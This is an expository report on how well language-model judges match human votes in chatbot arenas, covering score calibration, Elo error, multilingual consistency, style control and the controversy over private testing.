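The metric was agreement with single votes, which distinguishes judges with far less data than Spearman correlation does. With 6,500 verdicts each, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 matched 50% of votes and the 32-billion version matched 48%, with standard errors of 0.6 points. Guessing matches 33%, since a tie is a third option. The two Spearman correlations were 0.88 and 0.90, with standard errors of 0.07 and 0.05, so they were far too noisy to separate the two judges.

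This shortcut selects judges that make few errors, but it ignores whether those errors favour particular generators, and only errors that do so remain after averaging. Salinas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not select against bias, but they found that the judges that agreed most with voters also changed their verdicts least when the order of the answers was swapped.

The choice of model mattered most, followed closely by the form of the verdict. Scoring each answer from 0 to 10 worked best, ahead of naming the better answer or choosing from a scale of preferences. Showing the answers in both orders helped, and a high temperature hurt. Asking the judge to explain its choice, as MIRAGE-Bench does, or to write its own answer first, as Arena-Hard does, also hurt. The models tested were from 2024, and Salinas and colleagues warn that the advice could change for models trained to reason.

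On fresh contests, the best large judge from the search matched 49% of votes at $0.48 per 1,000 verdicts. GPT-4o mini with Arena-Hard's instructions matched 50% at $1.20, and always picking the longer answer matched 42%. The search found a judge with open weights that was cheaper than GPT-4o mini but not more accurate.

### From two scores to a rating

Lushtaku and colleagues built these settings into JudgeArena. By default, the judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 10 and no explanation. JudgeArena turns the difference between the scores into a probability that A's answer is better:

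q = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × (score of A − score of B)))

The slope of 0.3 sets how quickly q approaches 0 or 1 as the score difference grows. Scores of 10 and 1 give q = 0.94, 10 and 9 give 0.57, and equal scores give 0.50.

The Bradley–Terry fit can use these probabilities directly. Where a plain verdict adds log P(winner beats loser) to the sum behind the fit, a soft verdict adds

q × log P(A beats B) + (1 − q) × log P(B beats A)

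A verdict of 0.94 counts as 94% of a win for A and 6% of a win for B, and the rest of the fit is unchanged.

Suppose A outscores B in six of ten contests and loses the other four. Counting only wins and losses puts A 70 Elo points ahead. If every contest has a margin of five points, the soft verdicts give A a 56% win rate and a lead of 44 Elo points. If every margin is one point, the lead is only 10. If A wins its six contests by one point and loses the other four by three, the order reverses and B leads with a 54% win rate.

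### Close competitors and low correlations

Lushtaku and colleagues' English test, introduced in the first section, used 100 prompts for each of 20 generators from LMArena's 2025 release. Kappa was only 0.17, and Spearman correlation was about 0.7. The low kappa is partly due to the votes themselves, since the researchers' own kappa with the visitors' votes was about 0.2 when they judged 200 contests in French and English.

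The Spearman correlations are too uncertain to use for comparing judges. Among three sizes of Qwen3.5, kappa rose with model size, from 0.12 to 0.14 to 0.15, but the smallest model had the highest Spearman correlation. That correlation was 0.75, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.93.

Correlations were higher in earlier tests of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and Lushtaku and colleagues attribute the drop to their choice of generators, which were strong and close together. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a judge misses each generator's rating by about 50 Elo points, in random directions. If the generators' ratings have a standard deviation of 150 points, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ones is about

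150 / √(150² + 50²) = 0.95

If the standard deviation is 50 points, the same judge gets only 0.71, because the differences it has to detect are now only as large as its errors.

Kargi and Salinas tested eight open judges on a larger set of 55 generators. Kappa was between 0.15 and 0.23, not much higher than in JudgeArena's test, but Spearman correlation was between 0.87 and 0.98.

### What an error of 54 points allows

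Lushtaku and colleagues fitted ratings to Gemma 4 31B's soft verdicts on 2,000 contests. These ratings differed from those based on human votes by an average of 54 Elo points. Plain verdicts gave a larger error. Some of the 54-point difference probably comes from the human votes, because with about 200 contests per generator, a rating based on those votes alone is uncertain by roughly 50 points either way.

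A lead of 54 points means winning 58% of contests instead of 50%. That difference is small to someone choosing a chatbot, but large compared with the gaps at the top of a leaderboard. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's results, the ten leading models in the first week of September 2026 were only 15 points apart, with scores from 1,492 to 1,507.

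If the judge's errors average 54 points, follow a bell curve and are unrelated from one model to the next, it would correctly order two models 15 points apart about 56% of the time. The models would have to be about 120 points apart for it to be right 90% of the time. In Arena's ranking of November 22, 2026, the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 points, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 1,436 and the small Granite 4.1 8B had 1,305. The judge would put Gemini ahead of DeepSeek about five times in six and ahead of Granite almost always. A developer could use it to check whether a new model is closer to Granite or to the leaders, but not to claim that the model ranks first.

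These odds are rough for two reasons. The average error of 54 points comes from 20 generators in contests from 2025, and could be larger or smaller for the leaders of 2026. An average error also doesn't translate directly into ranking mistakes. A judge that spaces the generators too widely can have a large error and still rank them perfectly, while giving every model in September's top ten exactly 1,500 points would produce an average error of only 5 points without ranking them.

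Human votes didn't settle the order of that top ten either. The published margins of error ranged from ±3 to ±11 points, so the first four models were practically tied.

### Correcting the spacing

Kargi and Salinas found that much of the error in judge-made ratings comes from the spacing between ratings. Each of their eight judges compared the answers in about 25,000 contests, in both orders, and scored them on six criteria. Ratings fitted to plain wins, losses and ties were off by 46 points on average. The weakest quarter of generators was rated 61 points too low and the strongest quarter 40 points too high.

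The wider spread of ratings fits the earlier example, in which the judge picks the better answer more reliably than a single voter and so gives the stronger generator more wins. Random mistakes by the judge would have moved the ratings closer together.

To correct the scale, Kargi and Salinas turned the scores into soft verdicts, as in JudgeArena, but fitted the slope to human votes instead of fixing it at 0.3. For each generator tested, they fitted the slope using only votes on contests between the other generators, so the method can rate a new model that nobody has voted on. The fitted slopes ranged from 0.36 to 0.60 across judges. The average error fell to 17.9 points, and all eight judges had lower errors.

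The order of the generators hardly changed, with the Spearman correlation moving by at most 0.012. Most of the improvement seems to have come from making the verdicts less extreme rather than from using the size of the score margins. When Kargi and Salinas ignored the size of the margins and counted every win as 75% of a win, the average error was 17.5 points. However, they chose the 75% with hindsight, which someone rating a new model could not do.

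Adding more contests did not make plain verdicts as accurate as soft ones. As the number of contests per generator rose from 5 to 200, the typical error fell from 86 to 19 points with soft verdicts and from 123 to 47 with plain ones.

By the same rough calculation as before, a judge with an average error of 17.9 points would correctly order two models 15 points apart about two times in three, and the models would have to be about 40 points apart for it to be right 90% of the time. Kargi and Salinas also give each rating an interval, based on how far the judge's ratings of other generators were from the human ratings. For the best judge, intervals that should contain the human rating 90% of the time were typically 74 points wide, which is wide enough to hold the ratings of all ten of September's leaders.

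In a further test, they set the slope and the intervals using only generators that appeared before a May 2025 cutoff, then rated those that appeared later. The average error was 25 points, and the intervals, about 129 points wide, contained the human rating 93% of the time. This is encouraging for rating new generators, although the later ones appeared within a few months of the earlier ones.

Since July 30, 2026, Arena's leaderboards have included automatic ratings, called AutoEval scores, for models that are still awaiting votes. These scores come from a model that Arena trained on millions of its own votes. It predicts people's choices 8–10% more accurately than prompted judges such as GPT-5.

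### Agreement by language

To decide which languages JudgeArena should support, Lushtaku and colleagues compared the votes of three open judges with human votes in every language that had at least 100 contests across the arenas they had collected. They used up to 200 contests per language. In three languages, the interval around kappa included zero, so the judge's agreement with humans might have been due to chance, and JudgeArena leaves these languages out by default. It supports 33 languages.

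The test is a sensible minimum, but small samples make it hard to interpret. In English, with about 2,000 contests, kappa had a margin of error of ±0.03. The margin would be about ±0.10 with 200 contests and about ±0.14 with 100. A judge with a true kappa of 0.13, as good as some of the English ones, could therefore fail in a language with only 100 contests. A language can drop out because the judge reads it badly or because few of its speakers have voted. Passing shows only that the judge does better than chance. Lushtaku and colleagues also caution against comparing kappa between languages, since voters in some languages may read more carefully or ask easier questions.

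Kargi and Salinas also calculated ratings from the contests in each of 13 languages. The table gives the results for eight of these languages, based on soft verdicts and averaged over the judges.

| Language | Prompts | Average error (Elo) | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13,423 | 21 | 0.92 |
| Chinese | 2,308 | 28 | 0.89 |
| Vietnamese | 793 | 60 | 0.79 |
| German | 773 | 25 | 0.88 |
| Korean | 586 | 53 | 0.80 |
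| French | 331 | 36 | 0.74 |
| Czech | 217 | 81 | 0.69 |
| Persian | 158 | 91 | 0.78 |

A shortage of data explains part of the pattern. Persian had 158 prompts for 55 generators, or about six contests each. But Vietnamese had slightly more prompts than German and more than twice the error. The judges gave larger score differences in Vietnamese and Korean than in English, so using the same slope for every language spread the Vietnamese and Korean ratings too widely. Fitting a separate slope for each language made little difference in most languages and raised the Czech error from 81 to 103 points, because there were too few votes to fit the slope well.

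The human ratings in this comparison pool votes from all languages, and more than half of the voters wrote in English. If Persian speakers rank the generators differently from everyone else, a judge that matched the Persian speakers' rankings perfectly would still show an error. The table therefore can't show whether the judges agree with Persian speakers.

Kargi and Salinas had enough votes for a separate test only in French, thanks to compar:IA. With soft verdicts, the average error was between 31 and 50 points, and the Spearman correlation was between 0.58 and 0.79. Gemma 4 26B did best, and its error fell from 161 points with plain verdicts to 31 with soft ones.

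The two Qwen judges were among the most accurate on the general LMArena contests, but soft verdicts made their ranking worse on the French contests. Spearman correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.58 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.85 to 0.66 for Qwen3.5-27B, because the size of their score margins was almost unrelated to which answer French users preferred. Qwen3-32B also reversed its choice in 47% of contests when the answers swapped places. Researchers can detect such reversals without collecting votes, but they need votes from speakers of the language to test whether the margins track preferences.

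## How good a yardstick are human votes?

The tests in the last section count a judge as wrong whenever it disagrees with the vote. But a vote is one visitor's opinion, sometimes a hasty one, and another visitor might have picked the other answer. A judge that matches the votes therefore repeats any mistakes the visitors made.

### How far people agree with each other

When Lushtaku and colleagues judged 200 contests themselves, their kappa with the original voters was only 0.2. They write that their model judges do better than this, but the highest kappa in their English table is 0.17. With 200 contests, the margin of error is roughly 0.1 either way, so the researchers and the best model judges did about equally well.

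Whether 0.17 is a poor result depends on how readers would split on each contest. Suppose there are no ties, each side wins equally often, so that chance agreement is 50%, and in every contest 72% of readers prefer one answer and 28% the other. Two random readers then agree in 0.72² + 0.28² = 60% of contests, a kappa of about 0.2. An ideal judge that always picks the majority's answer matches a random reader 72% of the time, a kappa of 0.44. So a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other, but even an ideal judge's kappa is far below 1.

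Now suppose readers are unanimous on one contest in five and evenly split on the rest. Two readers again agree 60% of the time. But the evenly split contests have no majority, so the ideal judge also matches a reader only 60% of the time, and its kappa is 0.2.

If s is the share of readers who prefer the first answer in a contest, the kappa between two readers is the average of (2s − 1)² over all contests, and the ideal judge's kappa is the average of |2s − 1|. The ideal judge's kappa therefore lies between the readers' kappa and its square root. If the readers' kappa is 0.2, the ideal judge's is between 0.20 and 0.45, so a judge with a kappa of 0.17 could be close to the ideal judge's kappa or at less than half of it.

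Measuring how much voters agree requires several votes on the same contest, which public arenas rarely collect. In LMArena's release of about 140,000 contests from 2025, people voted on prompts they had written themselves, and the same prompt almost never recurs with another pair of generators, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*. PARIKSHA had three voters per contest, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.54, but many of its contests were probably easier to judge.

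Some of the disagreement arises because even careful readers have to guess what the asker wanted. Someone who asks for an explanation of inflation knows whether they wanted two sentences or two pages, but a second reader or a language model judge doesn't.

Random disagreement between voters averages out in a ranking, but disagreement between groups doesn't. If Korean speakers prefer one generator's answers and English speakers prefer another's, the overall ranking depends on which group casts more votes.

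### Who votes, and in which languages

English speakers vote most on LMArena. English makes up at least half of each of the three public releases that Lushtaku and colleagues used. French has an even larger share on compar:IA. The table compares the roughly 25,000 LMArena contests in Kargi and Salinas's tests with the prompts that Termignon and colleagues counted on compar:IA up to February 2026.

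| Language | LMArena contests | compar:IA prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 13,423 | 34,335 |
| Chinese | 2,308 | 563 |
| German | 773 | 1,067 |
| French | 331 | 357,842 |

compar:IA also has 2,571 prompts in Spanish, 1,240 in Danish and 384 in Arabic, and visitors vote on only some of their prompts. For French the supply is now good: Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, counted 137,293 French votes for one side or the other in compar:IA's release of July 2026.

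Much less is known about the voters. Arena describes them as a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, without giving shares. compar:IA records no age, occupation or education. Termignon and colleagues expect its volunteers to be more interested in AI than the general public. They also suspect that visitors hold back confidential work questions, because the service may publish every prompt, and that some vote without reading both answers. Schools and universities use the service heavily, and Latin, with 259 prompts, comes ahead of Portuguese. Pollsters correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but compar:IA can't do that without data on its voters.

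### The dispute over private testing

The companies that build the generators can influence an arena's ranking too. Singh, Nan and colleagues examined 2 million contests and 243 models from Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They found that companies could enter unreleased versions of a model under code names, look at the scores and publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, and Google had ten on the site early that year.

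A rating depends partly on luck, so the highest of several ratings tends to be too high. With 3,000 votes, chance typically moves a rating by about 6 Elo points. The highest rating among 50 identical versions of a model would then be about 14 points too high on average. In its reply, Arena estimates the effect at about 11 points for the same number of tests and votes.

Singh and colleagues give much larger figures from a simulation, about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objects that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It adds that if one version really is better, it deserves its high rating, and that helping a company find its best model is good. That is a fair answer to the charge of inflated scores, but a company that tests 27 versions is still more likely to find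 one that suits Arena's voters than a company that tests only one.

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the gap is ordinary noise because the margins of error overlap. That is true, but a company that can hide the lower score benefits from this noise.

Llama 4 also shows that companies may select for human preference. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version it entered was customised to optimise for human preference, according to a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025).

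Singh and colleagues' other main complaint is that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of contests, while the highest share for any model from Reka, a startup, was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them. Extra votes make a rating more precise without raising it, but a company can also train on the prompts it receives. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model as judge, so the result doesn't show a gain with human voters. It does suggest that training on arena data could raise a model's rating if a judge replaced the voters.

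The two sides disagree less than they seem to about how often open models took part in contests. Arena says the figure is 40.9%, not 8.8%. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for models with fully open licences and 29.7% for other models with downloadable weights, a total of 38.6%.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after one of those models seemed to appear too rarely. Arena sells evaluations to AI labs.

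Arena has changed a good deal since. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2025 it began giving less weight to contests whose models appear often. That month it also tightened its filter for repetitive prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. In September it began discarding votes from people with anomalous voting patterns and marking a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release. If the old votes stay in the calculation, 3,000 new ones would halve an 11-point excess in such a score.

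Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also commits Arena to publishing a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had quietly stopped appearing, while the official list had 47. But the policy still lets companies test several versions and see the results in private. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and cap the number of versions, for example at three at a time, and the policy does neither.

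Most of this matters little when a judge and the voters assess the same contests, as in the tests by Han and Kim and by Kargi and Salinas, because both rankings then cover the same versions of the models. It matters more when researchers compare Arena's published ranking with a judge's ranking on other prompts, as Pombal and colleagues did.

### What voters reward besides content

People like answers that look good. In August 2024, the group behind Chatbot Arena tried to separate this from the content, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Their method, *style control*, adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model:

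P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + …)))

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as length or the number of headings, lists or bold phrases. Each g is the weight of that feature, estimated together with the strengths a and b. The difference in length is divided by the total length, (length A − length B) / (length A + length B), so 20 extra words make a large difference between answers of 20 and 40 words but almost none between answers of 500 and 520.

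Length had the largest weight, 0.249, and no other weight exceeded 0.031. An answer one standard deviation longer had 28% better odds of winning, worth about 43 Elo points. Controlling for style moved several generators a long way in the rankings. The table also shows three generators on compar:IA, where Zilinskas and colleagues compared the live rankings with and without style control on July 27, 2026.

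| Generator | Arena | Rank from raw votes | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-5.3 | compar:IA, 2026 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | compar:IA, 2026 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | compar:IA, 2026 | 4 | 4 |

French voters seem to respond to somewhat different features. When Zilinskas and colleagues fitted formatting, length and language together, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% better odds of winning, and the same increase in length with 8% better odds. Varied vocabulary, measured as the share of different words in each stretch of 50, was associated with 17% better odds. The association with bold text was much weaker in conversations that continued past the first answer (3%, compared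 with 16% in single exchanges), but people choose whether to continue, so this doesn't prove that longer conversations make voters care less about formatting. Adjusting for formatting, length and language together moved 36 of 116 generators by at least ten ranks.

LMSYS admits that longer answers may really be better, so the adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the true one. An answer that works through a maths problem step by step is longer and also more likely to be right, and the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of correctness.

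Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether style control brings the ranking closer to benchmarks that don't use votes, as it might if it removes a bias. They found no improvement. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for length and language as well. The small drop for formatting is well within the margin of error. The index lacked scores for GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, so the comparison can't show whether the largest changes in rank were right. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that settling the question would require an experiment that varies the presentation while keeping the content fixed.

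Until then, anyone testing a judge on these votes has to decide whether style counts. A judge that puts GPT-5.3 first looks badly wrong against compar:IA's raw ranking and exactly right against the adjusted one. (Judges have their own weakness for length and formatting, which a later section takes up.)

### Is preference the right target?

One view is that rankings should measure what people prefer, quirks included. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" in a conference presentation of Chatbot Arena. The answers are for the person who asked, and nobody is better placed to say whether a birthday poem pleased them. Bold text that helps a reader find the important sentence makes the answer better. On this view, a judge is worse if it ignores formatting, and correcting the votes for style replaces the users' taste with the researchers'.

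The argument for using human votes is strong for poems but weak for a medicine dose or a legal deadline, where people ask because they don't know the answer, so a confident but wrong answer can easily win. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. Termignon and colleagues themselves warn that choosing between two answers can hide missing facts and safety problems.

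Judging cultural fit and checking facts also takes native speakers with clear instructions and enough time. In the WMT25 task, raters marked translations down for using formal Arabic where the task called for Egyptian, and PARIKSHA's annotators had to search the web to check facts. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues gathered preferences in 13 languages from annotators in more than 80 countries, but they note that some subjects need experts who are hard to recruit. Trained raters usually judge answers to prompts that somebody else wrote, so they can tell whether an answer is correct more easily than whether it is what the person wanted.

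For open-ended chat, few yardsticks are better than votes from speakers of the language, if there are enough votes. For a task like MIRAGE-Bench's, where the answer has to follow from given passages, trained raters who check the claims are a better yardstick. A judge that agrees well with arena votes on casual prompts, most of them in English, may still miss an unsupported claim in Telugu.

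## Does a judge apply the same standard in every language?

A judge applies different standards if it overlooks an unsupported claim in Telugu but catches the same claim in English. If it misses the claim in both languages, it is consistent, but both verdicts are wrong. Researchers can test for inconsistency without human labels by showing the judge the same content in several languages. To find out whether the verdicts are right, they need an answer key or people who read the language.

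A judge that approves every answer is perfectly consistent across languages but useless, so consistency alone doesn't show that a judge is accurate. PARIKSHA and JudgeArena measured agreement between judges and people in each language, but this doesn't isolate the judge's standard, because the prompts and the people also change from one language to the next.

### The same answers in 25 languages

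Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five judges human-written answers from five kinds of task: questions about a passage, maths problems, translation, summaries and dialogue. Each data set has the same items in at least four languages, and together they cover 25. The judges decided whether each answer was correct and, in a separate run, graded it from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu calculated Fleiss' kappa across languages, treating each language as a separate rater.

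The paper reports an average kappa of about 0.3, but the values in its main results average only 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. The highest is 0.54, for GPT-4o's yes-or-no verdicts on WikiLingua, a set of summaries.

These kappas make some judges look less consistent than they were. All the answers were correct, so a good judge accepts nearly all of them, and its verdicts in any two languages will mostly match by chance. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) warn in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* that kappa falls towards zero on such data even when raw agreement is high. If a judge accepts a share p of the answers, chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)², which lets readers calculate the raw agreement from kappa.

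| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, questions about a passage | 98% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, questions about a passage | 92% | 0.37 | 91% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 66% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, translation | 54% | 0.15 | 58% |

GPT-3.5's kappa was only 0.14 even though its agreement was 96%, while GPT-4o had a higher kappa of 0.54 but only 79% agreement. GPT-4o also rejected a third of the human-written summaries. Llama's verdicts on translations really were inconsistent, matching only slightly more often than coin tosses would.

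Judges' verdicts matched their English verdicts more closely in some languages than in others. On questions about a passage, kappa between a judge's English verdicts and its Spanish or German ones ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On maths problems in Telugu, kappa with the English verdicts was as low as 0.002.

Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Fu and Liu found no steady trend among versions of Qwen2.5 from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and on translation the 14-billion version did better than the largest. They also saw no clear benefit from multilingual training, because Aya Expanse 32B, which Cohere built for multilingual use, did no better than the general models. This may slightly understate Aya's performance, since its yes-or-no kappas averaged 0.27, the same as those of Qwen2.5 72B, a model more than twice its size.

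### A newer test with wrong answers included

Testing a judge only on correct answers cannot show whether it also accepts wrong ones. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) tested both, using 311 multiple-choice exam questions in 23 languages. They paired each question once with the right option and once with a wrong one, using the same wrong option in every language. The judge had to decide whether the proposed answer was correct.

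The judges tested were OpenAI's GPT-6.1, the open model Qwen3.8 27B, and Jev, a much cheaper model from TypeSafe AI that outputs probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts instead of writing text. The table gives each judge's percentage of correct verdicts in seven of the 23 languages, and its kappa across all 23.

| Language | GPT-6.1 | Jev | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.3 | 93.6 | 89.9 |
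| German | 96.1 | 92.8 | 87.8 |
| Albanian | 96.6 | 92.9 | 87.1 |
| Hindi | 96.1 | 88.6 | 77.8 |
| Swahili | 95.2 | 83.1 | 76.2 |
| Burmese | 94.9 | 83.8 | 66.4 |
| Yoruba | 93.1 | 74.9 | 68.8 |
| Kappa, 23 languages | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

GPT-6.1's kappa of 0.95 is far above anything in Fu and Liu's results. Part of the rise comes from the design, since half the answers are now wrong, which lowers chance agreement to about 50%. But raw agreement between any two languages is also higher, at about 97% for GPT-6.1 compared with roughly 80% for GPT-4o on Fu and Liu's maths problems. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but much of the improvement is probably real.

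The two cheaper judges both got worse in low-resource languages, but they made opposite errors. Jev mostly began to accept wrong answers that it had rejected in English. In the low-resource group, 10.5% of its verdicts changed from right to wrong and only 1.4% from wrong to right. Qwen's new mistakes were mainly rejections of correct answers. A project that replaced one judge with the other to save money would change its Burmese or Yoruba scores even if the generators' answers stayed the same.

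Some of these errors may occur because the judge lacks the correct answer, not because it misreads the language. A judge that is given the correct answer only has to compare the response with it. In that setting, *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports accuracies of 97% to 98% in Arabic, German and English for two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B. All three languages have plenty of training data, though, so these results don't show that a reference answer would make a judge accurate in Yoruba.

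### Changing the instructions

Changing the judge's prompt would be a simpler remedy than changing the judge. Mehrabi and colleagues tried nine prompting strategies on four open judges in 27 languages, 18 of them low-resource, and collected more than a million scores. Most of the scored answers were again human-written references. The strategies included asking for step-by-step reasoning, giving examples of good and bad answers, assigning the judge a role, and translating the instructions into the language of the answer.

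The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, while the choice of strategy explained only 1.2%. The combination of judge and strategy explained another 5.6%, so a strategy that raised one judge's scores could lower another's. Translated instructions are the clearest example. The first two rows of the table show how they changed scores on the five-point scale relative to a plain English prompt. The last two rows show the correlation with human scores on machine translations, mostly involving African languages.

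| | Gemma 3 27B | Aya Expanse 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in score | +0.83 | −0.32 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Change in Yoruba | +0.76 | −2.16 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Correlation, English instructions | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Correlation, translated instructions | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Most of Gemma's rise of 0.83 probably reflects unusually low scores with one prompt. With the plain English prompt, Gemma gave human-written answers to questions an average of only 2.29 out of 5, while with every other strategy its scores were in line with those of the other judges. Gemma's correlations are still slightly higher with translated instructions, and Aya's are higher with English ones. Native speakers had checked the translated prompts in only some of the languages, so bad translations may explain some of Aya's weaker results.

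Liu and colleagues found that translating the instructions made no clear difference to Jev, but the translated prompts were longer and cost more, so they recommend English instructions by default. That seems a sensible starting point for other judges too, though Mehrabi and colleagues' results suggest testing it on each one.

A prompt that makes a judge more consistent may not make it more accurate. Fu and Liu found that requiring GPT-4o to explain its grades raised the agreement between its grades in different languages, measured by kappa, from 0.25 to 0.32 on questions about a passage. Salinas and colleagues found that explanations lowered judges' agreement with voters in Chatbot Arena. Mehrabi and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning gave the most even scores across languages, but role prompting gave the scores that agreed best with human scores.

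### Are the verdicts right?

In the first large comparison with native speakers, *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023) checked GPT-4's scores against 20,000 human judgements on three writing tasks in eight languages and found that GPT-4 scored too generously. They concluded that anyone using such a judge should calibrate it against native speakers, especially in low-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts.

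*MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025) is the test closest to MIRAGE-Bench's task and also takes its questions from MIRACL. Five generators answered 250 questions in each of five languages (English, French, German, Hindi and Spanish), using five passages per question. Native speakers then marked whether the passages supported each sentence of the answer, which took about five and a half minutes per question.

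In an early English pilot, agreement among the expert annotators was low, and it rose only after the team gave them a flow chart to guide the decision. Fleiss' kappa then reached 0.70 to 0.88, depending on the language. Those figures come from only ten questions per language, and a single annotator labelled the remaining questions.

The team scored the judges by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported sentences that a judge accepts and the share of unsupported sentences that it rejects. Guessing would score 50%. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because a judge that accepted every sentence would score about 70%.

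When the prompt asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o mini reached 59.7% and Qwen2.5 32B reached 66.7%. Adding the annotators' guidelines to the prompt raised these to 71.6% and 72.6%, the best results. Asking for reasoning without the guidelines helped much less. Apparently the judges had been interpreting "supported" differently from the annotators, for example by accepting a sentence that was true but not in the passages.

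More than a year and a half later, Liu and colleagues got 73.5% from GPT-6.1 and 74.1% from Qwen3.8 on nearly the same sentences. The comparison isn't exact, because they also required each sentence to be relevant, asked for no explanation and set GPT-6.1 to low reasoning effort. Still, a judge with near-perfect marks on exam answers did hardly better here than a small model from 2024. Errors in the human labels may limit how high a judge can score, but the limit is unknown because most questions had only one annotator.

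GPT-6.1 scored 72% in English and 75% in Hindi on MEMERAG, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the questions and the mistakes differ from language to language. Faulty reasoning appeared in 10% of the English sentences and less than 2% of those in every other language.

Liu and colleagues also used MENLO, in which people rated answers in 47 language varieties. When two answers to a prompt had different ratings, GPT-6.1 picked the higher-rated one 72% of the time, with half credit if its choice changed when the answers swapped places. Qwen and Jev both scored about 75%, so the judge that was best at checking exam answers was not the best at predicting human ratings. GPT-6.1's scores ranged from 56% in Swedish to 93% in Egyptian Arabic written in Latin letters. With about 110 pairs per variety, each score is uncertain by roughly eight points either way. The scores show no general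 advantage for English, since GPT-6.1 scored between 66% and 73% in the four English varieties and 75% in Swahili.

Other tests target particular weaknesses. MM-Eval covers 18 languages and favours material from native speakers over translations, according to *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026). One part tests whether judges can distinguish words that sound the same, and another tests whether they notice when an answer slips into the wrong language. In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2026) had people rate multilingual dialogues between chatbots and simulated users, both played by language models. Leading judges did not reliably detect when a chatbot lacked empathy or common sense, or went off topic.

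### Judges that swap places

The difference in generosity between two judges can change with the language. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had six judges score the same software from 0 to 100, with prompts in eight languages. The study used 55 programming tasks and three test set-ups, for a total of 7,920 runs.

They then ranked the judges by the average score each one gave. The judge that gave the highest scores on average ranks first, but it may not be the most accurate. The ranking doesn't include the generators that wrote the software.

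In 7 of the 15 pairs of judges, the judge that gave higher scores changed between languages by more than chance would explain. GPT-4o scored the software 36 points higher than GPT-5.4 did in English and 11 points lower in Spanish. GPT-4o was the most generous judge in English, Chinese and Turkish, and Gemini 3 Flash was the most generous in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 and keeping the same pass mark would have made the test much harder in English and somewhat easier in Spanish.

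To remove these swaps, Mahmood and colleagues use *double-centering*, a standard operation from the analysis of variance. For each judge and language, it calculates

interaction = score − judge's mean − language's mean + grand mean

and subtracts the result from the judge's scores in that language. The interaction is what remains of a score after allowing for how generous the judge is in general and how high scores run in that language. Here is an invented example with two judges.

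| | English | Spanish | Swahili | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X, raw | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Judge Y, raw | 62 | 66 | 58 | 62 |
| Language's mean | 71 | 63 | 64 | 66 |
| Judge X, interaction | +5 | −7 | +2 | 0 |
| Judge Y, interaction | −5 | +7 | −2 | 0 |
| Judge X, corrected | 75 | 67 | 68 | 70 |
| Judge Y, corrected | 67 | 59 | 60 | 62 |

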